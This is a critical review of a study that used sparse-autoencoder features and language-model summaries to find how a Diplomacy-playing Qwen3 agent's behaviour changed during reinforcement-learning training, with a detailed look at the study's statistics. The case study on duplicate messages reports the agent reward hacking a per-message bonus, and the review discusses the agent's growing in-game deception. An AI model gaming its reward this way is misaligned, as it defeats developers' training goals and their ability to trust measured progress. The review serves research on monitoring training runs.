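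Leask and colleagues doubt that a larger dictionary would solve the problem. They looked for "canonical units", a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They found that small SAEs missed concepts, while features in large SAEs could often be split into simpler ones. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

An analyst can apply the same practical standard to groups. On held-out texts, the members of a useful group should change in the same direction, and the group should predict the outcome better than its best single member. Its label should fit the texts that activate each member, not just the most active one. The analyst should also repeat the clustering with different starting centres and values of $k$. If the contrite group appears in only one of ten runs, the hypothesis about the assistant's tone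 depends on an arbitrary setting.

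## Meta-Autointerp and language-model summaries of a Diplomacy training run

Bhalla and colleagues group features by calculating how similarly they fire. Yan and colleagues instead give a language model the features' labels and ask it to sort them into themes. They call this step Meta-Autointerp and each resulting group a Meta-Feature. They used it to study how an agent's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy. They also used a second pipeline, an LLM summariser, which condenses the transcripts without using features.

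### The game and the two training runs

In Diplomacy, each player controls a major power and competes for territories called supply centres. In the full-press version, players also negotiate in ordinary language, so they can promise peace and then attack. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, which played as France and used tools to send messages, write in a diary, submit orders and end phases. Each game lasted ten phases, and its transcript, including the agent's thinking, was about 50,000 tokens long.

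The agent received 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each it gave up, with a bonus of 0.2 for every centre above its starting number. It also received 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement phase, and lost 0.1 for a malformed tool call. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), had the agent play 16 games under the same conditions and compared each game's total reward with the group's average:

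$$A(\tau_i) = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R(\tau_j)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is one game and $R$ is its total reward. If the group averages 4 points, a game that earns 6 has an advantage $A$ of 2, and training makes the agent's text in that game more probable. A game that earns 3 has an advantage of −1, so its text becomes less probable. The advantage applies to the whole game, so it doesn't identify which actions earned the points.

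Each training step used eight groups of games, 128 games in total, and each run lasted 25 steps. Yan and colleagues made two runs, which produced 6,400 transcripts and cost about $30,000. The agent improved in only one run. Unless they state otherwise, they analyse 900 transcripts from that run, taking six games from each of six groups at every step.

### From transcripts to candidate features

The reader model is Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of about 262,000 features on a middle layer. Jiang and colleagues had already used a reader model this way, but on much shorter texts. A Diplomacy transcript is too long to process in one piece, so the software cuts it into windows of 1,024 tokens, each starting 512 tokens after the previous one. A game of 50,000 tokens produces nearly 100 windows. For every token, the software saves up to 100 of the most active features, for a total of about 6 billion activation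 values.

These values come from Gemma, not from the agent. Gutenberg, the company where Yan works, is still testing whether one model's features can substitute for another's.

Yan and colleagues then keep only the values on text that the agent wrote, dropping the system prompt, game updates and tool responses. Without this step, a feature for naval battles could rise because the game updates mentioned more of them, even if the agent wrote as before. But the reader model processes the whole window before the software drops anything, and its activations on each token depend on the tokens before it, so a rival's threat can still influence which features fire on the agent's reply.

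Next, the software gives each feature eight scores, one for each combination of the four kinds of pooling and two methods of comparing the pooled value with the training step. One method is Spearman's correlation. The other is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that either never falls or never rises, and so can follow a behaviour that appears suddenly at one step and then stays level. The features with the highest scores become candidates. Yan and colleagues sampled from the top 200 when they needed single features for experts to rate.

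About 60% of the features had a positive Spearman correlation with the training step. One possible reason is that the agent wrote more as training went on, which would raise the sums even if it kept saying the same kinds of things.

### From labels to themes

For each candidate feature, an explainer describes what the activating tokens have in common, the contexts in which they appear, and what they reveal about the agent. In the same response, it rates the feature from 1 to 5 on how interesting it is, how coherent its tokens are and how coherent its contexts are. The prompt reserves an interestingness rating of 5 for bugs in the environment, failure modes and significant learned behaviour, and assigns 2 to generic language patterns and 1 to punctuation. The pipeline removes every feature with an interestingness rating below 3.

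The explainer assigns these ratings to its own labels without testing the labels, as detection or fuzzing would. The filter also does not use the two coherence ratings, so a feature that fires on unrelated tokens can pass if its label sounds interesting.

The prompt also identifies the text as coming from an agent playing Diplomacy. This helps the explainer write labels that suit the game, but it may make them too specific. Neuronpedia labels feature 78,329 from the same SAE "levels of impact, difficulty, value" and shows passages from general chat data. An explainer given only Diplomacy passages for this feature might label it "assessing military threats". That could describe the passages fairly, but a rise in the feature could come from the agent discussing the value of something other than a military threat.

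A second prompt instructs a language model to group the surviving features into four to eight themes. The prompt includes a description of the prediction problem, such as telling early transcripts from late ones. Features in the same theme must change in the same direction. For each theme, the model writes a short name, a direction, a description of three to five sentences and a list of the features. The description should quote specific words and phrases, so that someone monitoring the agent could look for them. The description and direction together form a hypothesis. Yan and colleagues tested 29 Meta-Features in one experiment, so they presumably ran this prompt several times.

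The correlations show whether each feature rises or falls, but the language model selects the interesting features, groups them into themes, and determines how many themes there are and how broadly they are described. It can also leave features out, because the prompt doesn't require every feature to have a theme. Another run of the language model might group the same features differently, and Yan and colleagues don't report how stable the themes are.

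The prompt has no option for answering that the features have nothing in common, so the model would return at least four themes even if every candidate had risen by luck.

The examples in the prompts may also influence the results. The labelling prompt presents feature 4,866, which fires on possessive pronouns such as "our" and "my", as an example that deserves a 5 for interestingness. The grouping prompt uses the same feature in a sample theme about alliances. One of the pipeline's hypotheses, "Spheres of Sovereignty", is that the agent increasingly claims territory with possessive language such as "my territory" and "your domain". The hypothesis may well be right, but the researchers had already told the language model that possessives were worth noticing.

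### The Napoleon Meta-Feature

The clearest example is a Meta-Feature about Napoleon. It combines four features that rise during training, including one for references to Napoleon (feature 61,985), one for aristocratic titles, and one for royalty and empire. On its own, a rise in mentions of Napoleon might mean only that the agent had started making historical comparisons, but together the features suggested the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona, with royal titles and grandiose rhetoric. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026), Gutenberg's blog post about the project, points out that the agent was playing France, which would explain why the emperor was Napoleon.

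To plot the Meta-Feature over time, Yan and colleagues add up each feature's activations over a transcript and then average the four sums. Suppose the sums in one transcript are 120, 40, 30 and 10, which gives an average of 50. If the first doubles to 240 and the others don't change, the average rises to 80. A feature with large values can therefore produce most of the trend. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by standardising each feature before they average. Yan and colleagues also look at the features separately, and the features for empire and royal titles both rise sharply at step 13, so the trend doesn't depend on the Napoleon feature alone.

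The sum can also be inflated by duplicate messages, which the agent learned to send, so a single imperial greeting sent three times would count three times.

Yan and colleagues checked their features with two methods that don't use the SAE. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 to 50 keywords for each feature, and software counted them in the agent's messages, diary entries and other text. They adjusted the counts for the number and length of the agent's actions, so that longer transcripts alone couldn't raise them. In the second, they used text embeddings to measure how close each of these texts was in meaning to the feature's label. They report that both measures correlated strongly with the feature activations over training, but they don't give a number.

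This is good evidence that imperial vocabulary became more common, but the claim that the agent adopted a persona goes further. In one message that Yan and colleagues quote in another context, the agent greets Turkey "on behalf of the French Republic" and then refers to "our empires". A feature for empire would probably fire on that message, although the agent is speaking for a republic. Testing the persona claim would require reading a sample of early and late messages and counting how often the agent speaks as an emperor.

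### Hypotheses from summaries

The LLM summariser starts from the same kind of transcript. It adapts a method that Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic developed to monitor how people use AI systems that operate computers. It has three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash condenses each game from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000. The prompt asks for a timeline of the game's phases, with the exact text of every message and diary entry.
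2. The same model condenses the 36 game summaries from each training step into one summary of about 10,000 tokens. The prompt asks for common patterns, for what distinguished the best games from the worst, and for new behaviours.
3. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the summaries of all the steps and writes hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour changes during training.

Yan and colleagues added the second stage to show the final model how the agent changed from step to step. This stage also loses most of the detail. With 36 games in 10,000 tokens, each game gets about 280 tokens on average, or less than 1% of its original length. Even if the first summary quotes an odd message in full, the second is likely to omit it unless several games had something similar.

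The final prompt, like the grouping prompt, is written as if there is something to find. It asks for 10 to 20 hypotheses, each about a behaviour that increases or decreases, and Claude returned 14. Claude was also given the order of the summaries, which may have biased it towards finding fewer errors and better play late in training. Two of its hypotheses were that the agent struggled less with its tools and suffered fewer early eliminations. Repeating the final stage with the steps in a random order would show how much of these findings came from the content of the summaries rather than their order.

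One of Claude's hypotheses closely resembles an example in the prompt. The prompt illustrates the format with "Increasing Aggression", which describes a defiant tone, ultimatums and rejected demands. Claude returned "Increasing Diplomatic Aggression", and its description mentions the same three things. The agent may have become more aggressive, but we can't tell whether Claude found this in the summaries or took it from the example.

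The two pipelines may not have used the same games either. The final stage received 50 step summaries, each covering 36 games, for a total of 1,800. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* describes a set of 1,800 games from both training runs, but the main set for the features came only from the successful run. If Claude read the two runs together, a difference between them could have hidden a change during training or been mistaken for one.

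### Wording and strategy

Yan and colleagues found that the summariser tended to produce "global" hypotheses about strategy, while the features produced "local" ones about wording. The table pairs some of their hypotheses by subject:

| Subject | From SAE Meta-Features | From the LLM summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | More ultimatums with two choices and clear consequences | A more defiant or dictatorial tone |
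| Deception | More reflection on its own manipulation of others | More offers of peace just before an attack |
| Territory | More phrases such as "my territory" and "your domain" | More aggressive moves against Germany |
| Tools | Fewer tool errors and environment bugs | Less trouble submitting orders |
| No close match | More foreign languages and more garbled text | Riskier openings and fewer early eliminations |

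One hypothesis about deception is that the agent offers peace just before it attacks. Noticing this requires connecting a message with orders that may come thousands of tokens later. Gemma processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a feature can fire on that connection only if both parts fall in the same window. The summariser's timeline puts them close together. By contrast, a feature can easily detect a switch into Italian for a few messages, but that detail would probably be lost in two rounds of summarising.

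Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the text each method covers. The summaries cover whole games, including board updates, while the feature scores cover only what the agent wrote. An early elimination appears mostly in the board updates, so the features would capture it only if the agent wrote about it. The prompts probably contribute too. The model is asked for specific words and phrases in the grouping prompt, but for shared strategies and common mistakes in the second summarising prompt.

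The division isn't complete, since both pipelines found threats and problems with tools. This overlap gives some support to those hypotheses, because the feature scores don't depend on what a language model includes in a summary. Features also have a value for every transcript, so researchers can see when a behaviour appeared, such as the imperial vocabulary at step 13. To track the summariser's hypothesis that the agent takes more risks, they would have to go back and rate the transcripts.

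Yan and colleagues conclude that the two pipelines complement each other. Gutenberg reports the same from later work comparing features with language-model judges on agent transcripts. Gutenberg has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it offers its software to developers, but the hypotheses from the two pipelines do differ in the way Yan and colleagues describe.

### An early sign of a failing run

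In their first case study, Yan and colleagues tested whether features could have been used to detect that the second run was going wrong. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, when the successful one pulled ahead. At each step, they fitted a logistic regression on 20 features to predict which run a transcript came from. They measured its accuracy by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to four-fifths of the transcripts and testing it on the rest. The AUC was at least 0.8 from step 6 and nearly perfect after step 9.

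Most of this came from a single feature. The researchers read the passages on which it fired and found that it responded to correct use of the tool for ending a phase. Its activity changed sharply from step 6 of the successful run, as the agent learned to use the tool, but stayed about the same throughout the other run.

A warning three steps early would be valuable, since each step takes 128 games. But the regression was fitted to transcripts already labelled by run, so it showed that the two runs differed by step 6, not that one of them would fail. Two successful runs might also be easy to tell apart, for instance if one agent favoured alliances with England and the other with Italy. With only one run of each kind, and a feature identified after the outcome was known, the researchers cannot estimate how often such a warning would be right. To do that, they would have to choose the feature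 and a threshold in advance, then test them on new runs.

The researchers could also have measured the behaviour without the feature. Tool calls appear in the transcripts, so counting successfully ended phases would probably have shown the same split. The feature was useful because it drew attention to something nobody had thought to count. To test whether the behaviour caused the poor results, the researchers could then have explained the tool more clearly in the agent's instructions and trained again.

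### Duplicate messages and diary entries

The second case study began with a feature that fired when the agent sent duplicate messages. The obvious explanation is that the agent earned 0.02 points for each message in a movement phase, whatever the message said. Fifty messages were worth as much as the basic reward for gaining a supply centre. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* gives the reward as 0.2 per message, which would reduce the number needed to five. In either case, the agent was reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of playing better.

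While looking into this, Yan and colleagues read the part of the transcripts that the SAE had led them to. They noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A second feature captured these entries, and its activity correlated strongly with the first feature's. A text search for repeated messages and entries confirmed what the two features were detecting.

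Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. A later abstract of the paper calls it a novel pattern in which rewarded behaviours generalise to "structurally similar but unrewarded actions". If that is right, developers who remove a flawed reward might also need to look for its effects on actions it did not reward.

There are at least two other explanations. GRPO gives everything in a game the same advantage, so if games with many duplicate messages earned more reward, training would also have reinforced any duplicate diary entries in those games. The agent may also have become more repetitive in general. Another Meta-Feature described garbled text that became more common during training, so the agent's writing was getting worse in other ways. In either case, the two kinds of duplicate would increase together without the agent having generalised from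 one to the other.

Training another agent without the reward for messages would help test whether that reward causes the duplicate diary entries. If the duplicates still appeared, the reward couldn't be the whole explanation. If they disappeared, the reward would be a likely cause, but the researchers would still need to determine whether it acted through generalisation or through the way GRPO shares credit across a game.

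### Changing the reader, the data and the target

Yan and colleagues also varied parts of the feature pipeline to see which mattered. They judged each version by its significance rate, the share of its hypotheses that significantly helped language-model judges tell early passages from late ones. The main version's rate was 90%.

They first added four more SAEs, each with about 262,000 features. Two were for earlier and later layers of Gemma 3 27B, and two were for the smaller 12B and 4B models. They also ran the main SAE on two sets of game summaries, one of which kept all the agent's tool calls word for word. A single Meta-Autointerp run on all these features had a significance rate of 94%. With 29 hypotheses, one more success changes the rate by more than three points, so this is hardly an improvement. The rates for the individual models, layers and data sources were also similar.

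This suggests that a small reader model may be good enough, which would make the method much cheaper. But the significance rate doesn't measure how many different behaviours a version finds. A 4B model could miss all the subtler ones and still score as well as a 27B model on the hypotheses it produced. The result for summaries is also interesting because a summary can bring a promise and its betrayal into the same window, which might let features capture some of the strategic behaviour they miss in the full transcripts.

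Of the eight ways of scoring features, the sum with Spearman's correlation had the highest rate. Yan and colleagues kept all eight because the methods tended to find different kinds of features.

They also tried two other target variables. In one version, they compared features with each game's reward instead of the training step. In the other, they subtracted a feature's average in the failed run from its average in the successful run and looked for differences that grew or shrank during training. The significance rate was about the same for all three targets.

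In the last experiment, filtering out uninteresting features raised the rate for single-feature hypotheses, but it stayed below the rate for Meta-Features, which barely changed. The model that groups the features may already leave out the uninteresting ones, since it doesn't have to use every feature and is instructed to look for themes that distinguish early transcripts from late ones. If so, some of the advantage of Meta-Features would come from a second round of selection, not from combining features. Yan and colleagues could separate the two effects by having the same model choose the best single features, without grouping them, and describe each in as much detail as a Meta-Feature.

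## How well the Diplomacy hypotheses passed their tests

Yan and colleagues tested their hypotheses in four ways. Experts rated them, language models and then volunteers used them to tell early passages from late ones, and an untrained agent received some of them as instructions. The results conflict. Most of the hypotheses that experts rated highest did not help the volunteers. The figures below come from the paper's second version (February 2026). In a later abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Yan and colleagues repeat the two headline results unchanged: 90% of Meta-Features were significant, and the instructions raised the agent's score by 14.2%.

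### Ratings by the environment's developers

Three people who had built and debugged the Diplomacy environment each rated 54 hypotheses. They saw an explanation and three examples for each hypothesis, but not its source. They answered yes or no on whether it helped them understand how behaviour changed and was worth exploring, and on whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

| Source | Hypotheses | Helpful | Interpretable |
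|---|---|---|---|
| LLM summariser | 14 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Meta-Features | 20 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Three raters voting on 14 hypotheses give only 42 votes, so the summariser's lead over the Meta-Features in helpfulness amounts to about two votes. The gap between Meta-Features and single features is larger, at 13 votes out of 60, but some of it may be because the single features had not been filtered to keep only interesting ones.

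The instructions to raters may also have favoured hypotheses about strategy. Their example of a helpful hypothesis was that the agent increasingly uses deception to mislead opponents, which closely resembles one of the summariser's hypotheses. Their example of an unhelpful one was about a token at the end of sentences. The raters were not asked to check whether a hypothesis was true, and a developer could reasonably want to explore a claim about growing deception even if the agent had been equally deceptive all along.

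### The judge test and McNemar's test

The judge test has the same format as in the hotel example, with 250-token passages. Yan and colleagues used three language models as judges and report 50 pairs of passages for each hypothesis.

They then applied McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. The hotel judge's totals, 26 right answers out of 50 without the hypothesis and 37 with it, could come from the following answers:

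| | Right with hypothesis | Wrong with hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without** | 21 | 5 |
| **Wrong without** | 16 | 8 |

On 29 pairs, the judge was right both times or wrong both times. McNemar's test ignores these and looks at the other 21, where the hypothesis corrected 16 answers and spoiled 5. If the hypothesis made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ answers spoiled and $c$ corrected, where $b$ is the smaller number, the exact p-value is

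$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{b+c}{i}\Big/\,2^{\,b+c}$$

With 5 answers spoiled and 16 corrected, the p-value is 0.027, so the uplift of 22 percentage points is significant. The same uplift would not be significant if the judge had changed more answers in both directions. With 13 spoiled and 24 corrected, for example, the p-value would be about 0.10.

In this test, 26 of 29 Meta-Features (90%) significantly improved the judges' accuracy, compared with 9 of 20 single features (45%) and 3 of the summariser's 14 hypotheses (21%).

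### Passages chosen to fit the hypothesis

These rates depend on how Yan and colleagues chose the passages. They drew one passage in each pair from those on which the feature fired strongly, and the other at random. If the hypothesis is that a behaviour increases, the late passage is the one on which the feature fired strongly. For the summariser's hypotheses, which have no features, they used passages that a language model had cited as illustrations.

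Suppose the agent mentions the weather in 5% of passages throughout training, but a language model hypothesizes that it does so more and more. The software picked the late passages in the test because they mention the weather, while only about one in 20 of the early passages does. A judge who reads the hypothesis will choose the passage about the weather as the later one and nearly always be right, even though the hypothesis is false.

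We can work out the expected accuracy in general. Let $p_E$ and $p_L$ be the shares of early and late passages that show the behaviour. Assume the judge picks the passage that shows it, and guesses if both or neither do. If the researchers draw both passages at random, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_L - p_E)$$

If they choose the late passage because it shows the behaviour, $p_L$ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to

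$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_E$$

The result no longer depends on the real value of $p_L$, so it doesn't depend on whether the behaviour became more common. In the weather example, the judge would be right 97.5% of the time. On 50 pairs, the hypothesis might correct 24 of the judge's answers and spoil one, which gives a p-value of about 0.0000015. A hypothesis could even pass if it had the direction of the change wrong. If mentions of the weather fell from 10% of passages to 1%, a judge told that they had increased would still be right 95% of the time.

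The second formula may also explain why the three sources' results differed so much. A behaviour that is rare and easy to recognise, such as writing in Italian, can bring accuracy close to 100%. For an aggressive tone that already appears in 60% of early passages, accuracy can't exceed 70%. Many of the summariser's hypotheses describe broad behaviours like this, and others describe behaviours that are hard to recognise in 250 tokens.

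The 26 successes are therefore decent evidence that Meta-Feature labels describe the passages on which their features fire most strongly, but weak evidence for the hypotheses themselves, which are that the behaviours became more or less common during training.

Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both passages at random. The uplift was then only about 7 to 8 percentage points, and they give no figure for Meta-Features under this method. An uplift of 7.5 points would still be substantial, since by the first formula it corresponds to a behaviour that is 15 percentage points more common in late passages than in early ones. But 50 pairs are too few to detect it reliably. For example, if 14 answers became right with the hypothesis and 10 became wrong, the uplift would be 8 points and the p-value 0.54. Yan and colleagues point out that random sampling costs more because it needs more passages.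 That is a fair reason to avoid it in early exploration, but the cheaper method measures something different.

### Three judges and one training run

Yan and colleagues pooled the answers of their three judges. To justify this, they measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.04 without the hypotheses and 0.61 with them. With the hypothesis, all three judges gave the same answer 71% of the time, and 97% of those answers were right. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypothesis provides a real shared signal.

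The judges' agreement shows that they understood the label and could recognise it in the passages, but they would agree just as well about whether a passage mentioned the weather. We would also expect their unanimous answers to be highly accurate when the researchers have chosen one passage to fit the label.

Agreement between the judges is also a reason to be careful about pooling their answers, because McNemar's test assumes the answers are independent. Suppose a hypothesis corrects one judge's answers on eight pairs and makes them wrong on two, giving a p-value of 0.11. If two more judges give exactly the same answers, pooling raises the counts to 24 and 6 and lowers the p-value to 0.0014, even though no new passages have been judged. With a kappa of 0.61, the judges don't always agree, so the real distortion would be smaller. Taking a majority vote of the three judges on each pair would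 avoid it.

The passages also came from the same training run in which Yan and colleagues had looked for features that changed, so even fair sampling would not have ruled out luck. They had analysed only 36 of the 128 games at each step, so the other 92 could have served as held-out data.

Held-out games from the same run would protect against luck in the choice of games, but not against peculiarities of the run. All the games at one step come from the same version of the agent, so the 900 transcripts represent 25 successive versions, each of which inherits most of its habits from the one before. If the agent starts using royal titles by chance at step 13 and keeps doing so, thousands of later passages will show the habit even though it arose only once. Another run with the same rewards might never produce it. We can't learn whether it would from the 50 pairs per hypothesis, or even from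 5,000, if they all come from the same run.

### P-values that don't match the uplifts

One of the single features in the results table, a set of alliance words such as "cooperation" and "interests", has an uplift of 35 percentage points and a p-value of 0.071. An ordinary McNemar test on 50 pairs can't produce both numbers. An uplift of 35 points would be a net gain of 17.5 pairs, so the nearest possible values are 17 and 18. Even if the judge changed as many answers as possible, with 33 corrected and 16 made wrong, the p-value would be only about 0.02.

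A smaller test doesn't explain it either. Seven extra correct answers out of 20 would be exactly 35%, but with 20 answers no p-value between 0.065 and 0.092 is possible. With 40 or more answers, the p-value is always below 0.04.

The most likely explanation is that Yan and colleagues adjusted the p-values for the number of hypotheses they tested. The table also lists the same p-value for different uplifts, with 0.653 for both 26.7% and 20.0%, and 0.749 for both 20.0% and 14.3%. Adjustments that control the false discovery rate often produce such repeats.

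Adjusting the p-values would be good practice, but it makes the significance rates harder to interpret. The table lists no single-feature or summariser hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05, although nine single-feature and three summariser hypotheses are supposed to be significant. If the table lists the hypotheses with the largest uplifts, the 45% and 21% rates must come from the unadjusted p-values, and the 90% rate for Meta-Features may too.

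The number of pairs also seems to have varied. Two of the summariser's hypotheses have uplifts of 14.3% and 12.5%, or one in seven and one in eight, which are impossible with 50 pairs or with the 150 answers that three judges would give. If the summariser's hypotheses had fewer pairs because suitable citations were scarce, they also had less chance of reaching significance.

### Volunteers try the hypotheses

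Yan and colleagues then set people the same kind of task. Thirty-two volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, 12 from Meta-Features and six from the summariser. Each hypothesis had five pairs of passages. Volunteers answered up to ten questions each, first judging five pairs without hypotheses and then the same five with them. They took about ten minutes on average, and three of them, drawn at random, received $25.

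| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres of sovereignty | SAE | 1.00 | +52 |
| More focus on attacking Germany | Summariser | 0.89 | +41 |
| Imperial roleplay | SAE | 0.83 | +35 |
| Ultimatums | SAE | 0.80 | +32 |
| Coalition building | SAE | 0.75 | +27 |
| Game-theoretic reasoning | SAE | 0.71 | +23 |
| Assertions of military strength | SAE | 0.62 | +15 |
| Machiavellian self-reflection | SAE | 0.60 | +12 |
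| Reciprocal exchange | SAE | 0.46 | −2 |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | 0.33 | −15 |
| More diplomatic aggression | Summariser | 0.33 | −15 |
| Corrupted text | SAE | 0.29 | −19 |
| Fewer tool and environment errors | SAE | 0.25 | −23 |
| More diplomatic deception | Summariser | 0.25 | −23 |
| More tolerance of risk | Summariser | 0.22 | −26 |
| Fewer early eliminations | Summariser | 0.20 | −28 |
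| Foreign languages | SAE | 0.20 | −28 |
| Less trouble with tools | Summariser | 0.00 | −48 |

Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses and one of the summariser's six raised accuracy, while the rest lowered it. Yan and colleagues conclude that even interesting SAE features, and most of the summariser's hypotheses, may be "worse than useless to humans".

There are too few answers to support that conclusion for any particular hypothesis. The 277 answers are spread over 18 hypotheses and two conditions, which leaves about eight per hypothesis in each condition. The accuracies are consistent with samples this small, since eight out of nine is 0.89 and five out of seven is 0.71.

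Someone who guesses on eight pairs will get at least six right 14% of the time. Among 18 useless hypotheses, we would expect two or three to reach an accuracy of 75% or more by luck. The chance of guessing all eight right is only one in 256, but even a perfect score might not pass McNemar's test. If volunteers were right on four of eight pairs without the hypothesis and on all eight with it, four answers would have changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, giving a p-value of 0.125.

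The baseline also has a problem. Yan and colleagues describe uplift as a comparison on identical pairs, but every uplift in the table is the accuracy minus 0.48, apart from rounding. They seem to have subtracted the average accuracy without hypotheses across all pairs, which ignores differences in difficulty between the pairs. If volunteers without the hypothesis had given seven right answers out of eight on the "spheres of sovereignty" pairs, its uplift would be 12 points, not 52.

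Averages over many hypotheses are more informative. Accuracy averaged about 57% for the SAE hypotheses and 32% for the summariser's. Over all 18 it was 48.5%, almost exactly the baseline, so having a hypothesis made no difference overall. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 29 points, whereas eight random guesses per hypothesis would give about 18, so some hypotheses probably did change people's answers. But with only five pairs per hypothesis, an unusual pair could mislead several volunteers in the same way.

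Three of the 18 hypotheses describe decreases: in tool errors (25% accuracy), trouble with tools (0%) and early eliminations (20%). To apply one of these, a volunteer has to pick the passage without the behaviour as the later one, which is easy to get backwards. If volunteers saw an error message and picked that passage as the later one, their low scores would be evidence that tool errors did decrease. Alternatively, the later passages in the five pairs may have shown more of the behaviour. Yan and colleagues could check by reading the pairs, or by rewording the hypotheses, for example as "tool errors are more common early in training".

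The volunteers may have had a harder but fairer test than the language models, so it would also be wrong to conclude that language models can use hypotheses that people can't. Several of the volunteers' pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language, which shouldn't have happened if the researchers chose one passage in each pair because an accurately labelled feature fired on it. Giving the language models the volunteers' 90 pairs would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the sampling, and would cost very little.

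### Seeming helpful and being useful

Experts rated the summariser's hypotheses highest, but these hypotheses had the worst results with both the language models and the volunteers. The hypothesis about growing deception, which resembled the raters' example of a helpful hypothesis, lowered volunteers' accuracy to 25%.

Yan and colleagues suggest that short passages put the summariser's hypotheses at a particular disadvantage, because those hypotheses describe behaviour that depends on longer context. This is plausible, since a claim about early eliminations can't help anyone who sees only a few sentences of diplomacy. A developer reading whole games might find the same claim very useful, so the ratings and the test results may both be accurate, but for different tasks.

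The ratings still can't replace a test, because they depend partly on how interesting a hypothesis sounds. A language model can write an interesting hypothesis whether or not the data support it.

### Using the hypotheses as instructions

In their last test, Yan and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3 model ten behaviours to imitate while it played France. Each behaviour came with three example passages from the training run. The other players had only the standard instructions, as did France in the control games. The average score was 43.65 ± 8.06 with the behaviours and 38.20 ± 2.24 without them, a gain of 5.45 points, or 14.2%. The researchers report a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006.

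They describe ten games in each condition, but their statistics fit 20. The t-statistic divides the difference in means by its standard error. If the ± values are standard deviations and each condition has $n$ games, then

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

The t-statistic is 2.91 for $n = 20$ and 2.06 for $n = 10$. With ten games each, the p-value would be about 0.05, or slightly higher if the test allows for unequal variances.

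The scoring system also suggests that there were 20 games in each condition, so the reported p-value is probably right. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software for testing language models at the game, and three of the researchers also worked on the study of the training run. A player's score in that software is the sum of three whole numbers: the year it survives to, the supply centres it holds and, if it wins, the years left. If the prompt experiment used the same score, the reported average of 43.65 can't come from ten games, because the total would be 436.5, which isn't a whole number, but it can come from 20 games with a total of 873.

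The same formula may explain why the scores varied so much more with the instructions. Duffy and colleagues stopped their games in 1925, and a player needs 18 supply centres to win. If years are counted from 1900, a player who survives without winning can score at most 25 + 17 = 42. An average of 43.65 would then mean that the instructed agent won some games. Early wins earn a large bonus, so a few of them may have raised the average more than slightly better play in every game.

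The gain is probably real, but it is unclear what produced it. The control agent received no extra text, while the instructed agent received 30 passages of play and was told that these patterns went with successful training. Some passages contain specific opening moves, and one lists the orders for all three of France's starting units. An agent could benefit from copying those orders without using any of the ten behaviours.

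General encouragement to attack could also be enough to improve play. Duffy and colleagues wrote increasingly aggressive instructions without using any features. In the last version, they told the model that holding its position never wins. With those instructions, Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, won nine of ten games as France, up from three, and captured nearly twice as many supply centres. Several of the ten behaviours, such as ultimatums, assertions of military strength and bold openings, also encourage the agent to play aggressively.

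Not all ten behaviours were Meta-Features, although Yan and colleagues describe them that way. The last two, a focus on attacking Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the summariser. The researchers also left out imperial roleplay, foreign languages and corrupted text, which had all increased during training. Leaving out corrupted text makes sense if the aim is to help the agent win, but it means the experiment tests a selection of plausible advice and gives little evidence about whether behaviours that increase during training generally help.

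Some examples don't fit their headings. One passage listed under calculated risk-taking sets the priority as "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict", and another listed under private reflection on manipulation is a public announcement to all the players.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the behaviours together rather than one at a time. A stronger control would be a useful first step. One group of games could use instructions of the same length with passages from early in training, and another the aggressive instructions from the earlier study. If the hypotheses add something, they should work better than both controls.

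### How to repair the judge test

A corrected judge test would use the games that the researchers had not searched for features. With 92 unused games at each step, the first five and last five steps would provide 460 early games and 460 late ones. They would draw one passage at random from each game, without looking at which features fire. The passages could be longer than 250 tokens. A whole phase of the game is about 5,000 tokens long and would often include both a promise and the orders that break it.

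They should also match passages from early and late in training by game phase. Duffy and colleagues measured aggression in messages with a sentiment classifier and found that Qwen3 grew more aggressive as a game went on. Relations between players also tended to worsen as one of them gained supply centres. An agent that learns to conquer more territory may therefore sound more hostile late in training without having learned a more hostile style. Also matching on the number of supply centres would help to separate a change in style from the effect of holding more territory.

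A more efficient test would have the judge read one passage at a time and say whether it shows the behaviour, without knowing when the passage was written. If the behaviour rises from 5% of passages to 10%, the judge's accuracy in the paired test rises by only 2.5 points, and detecting an increase that small could take thousands of pairs. Comparing the two percentages directly would take about 430 passages from each end of training for an 80% chance of a significant result, so the unused games would be just enough.

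For hypotheses about strategy, the judge could check specific events. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the promises a player made, and had a second instance check them against the player's next orders. On 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time. Applying this method to the training run would give the rate of broken promises at each step, which would test for growing deception much better than asking which of two messages came later.

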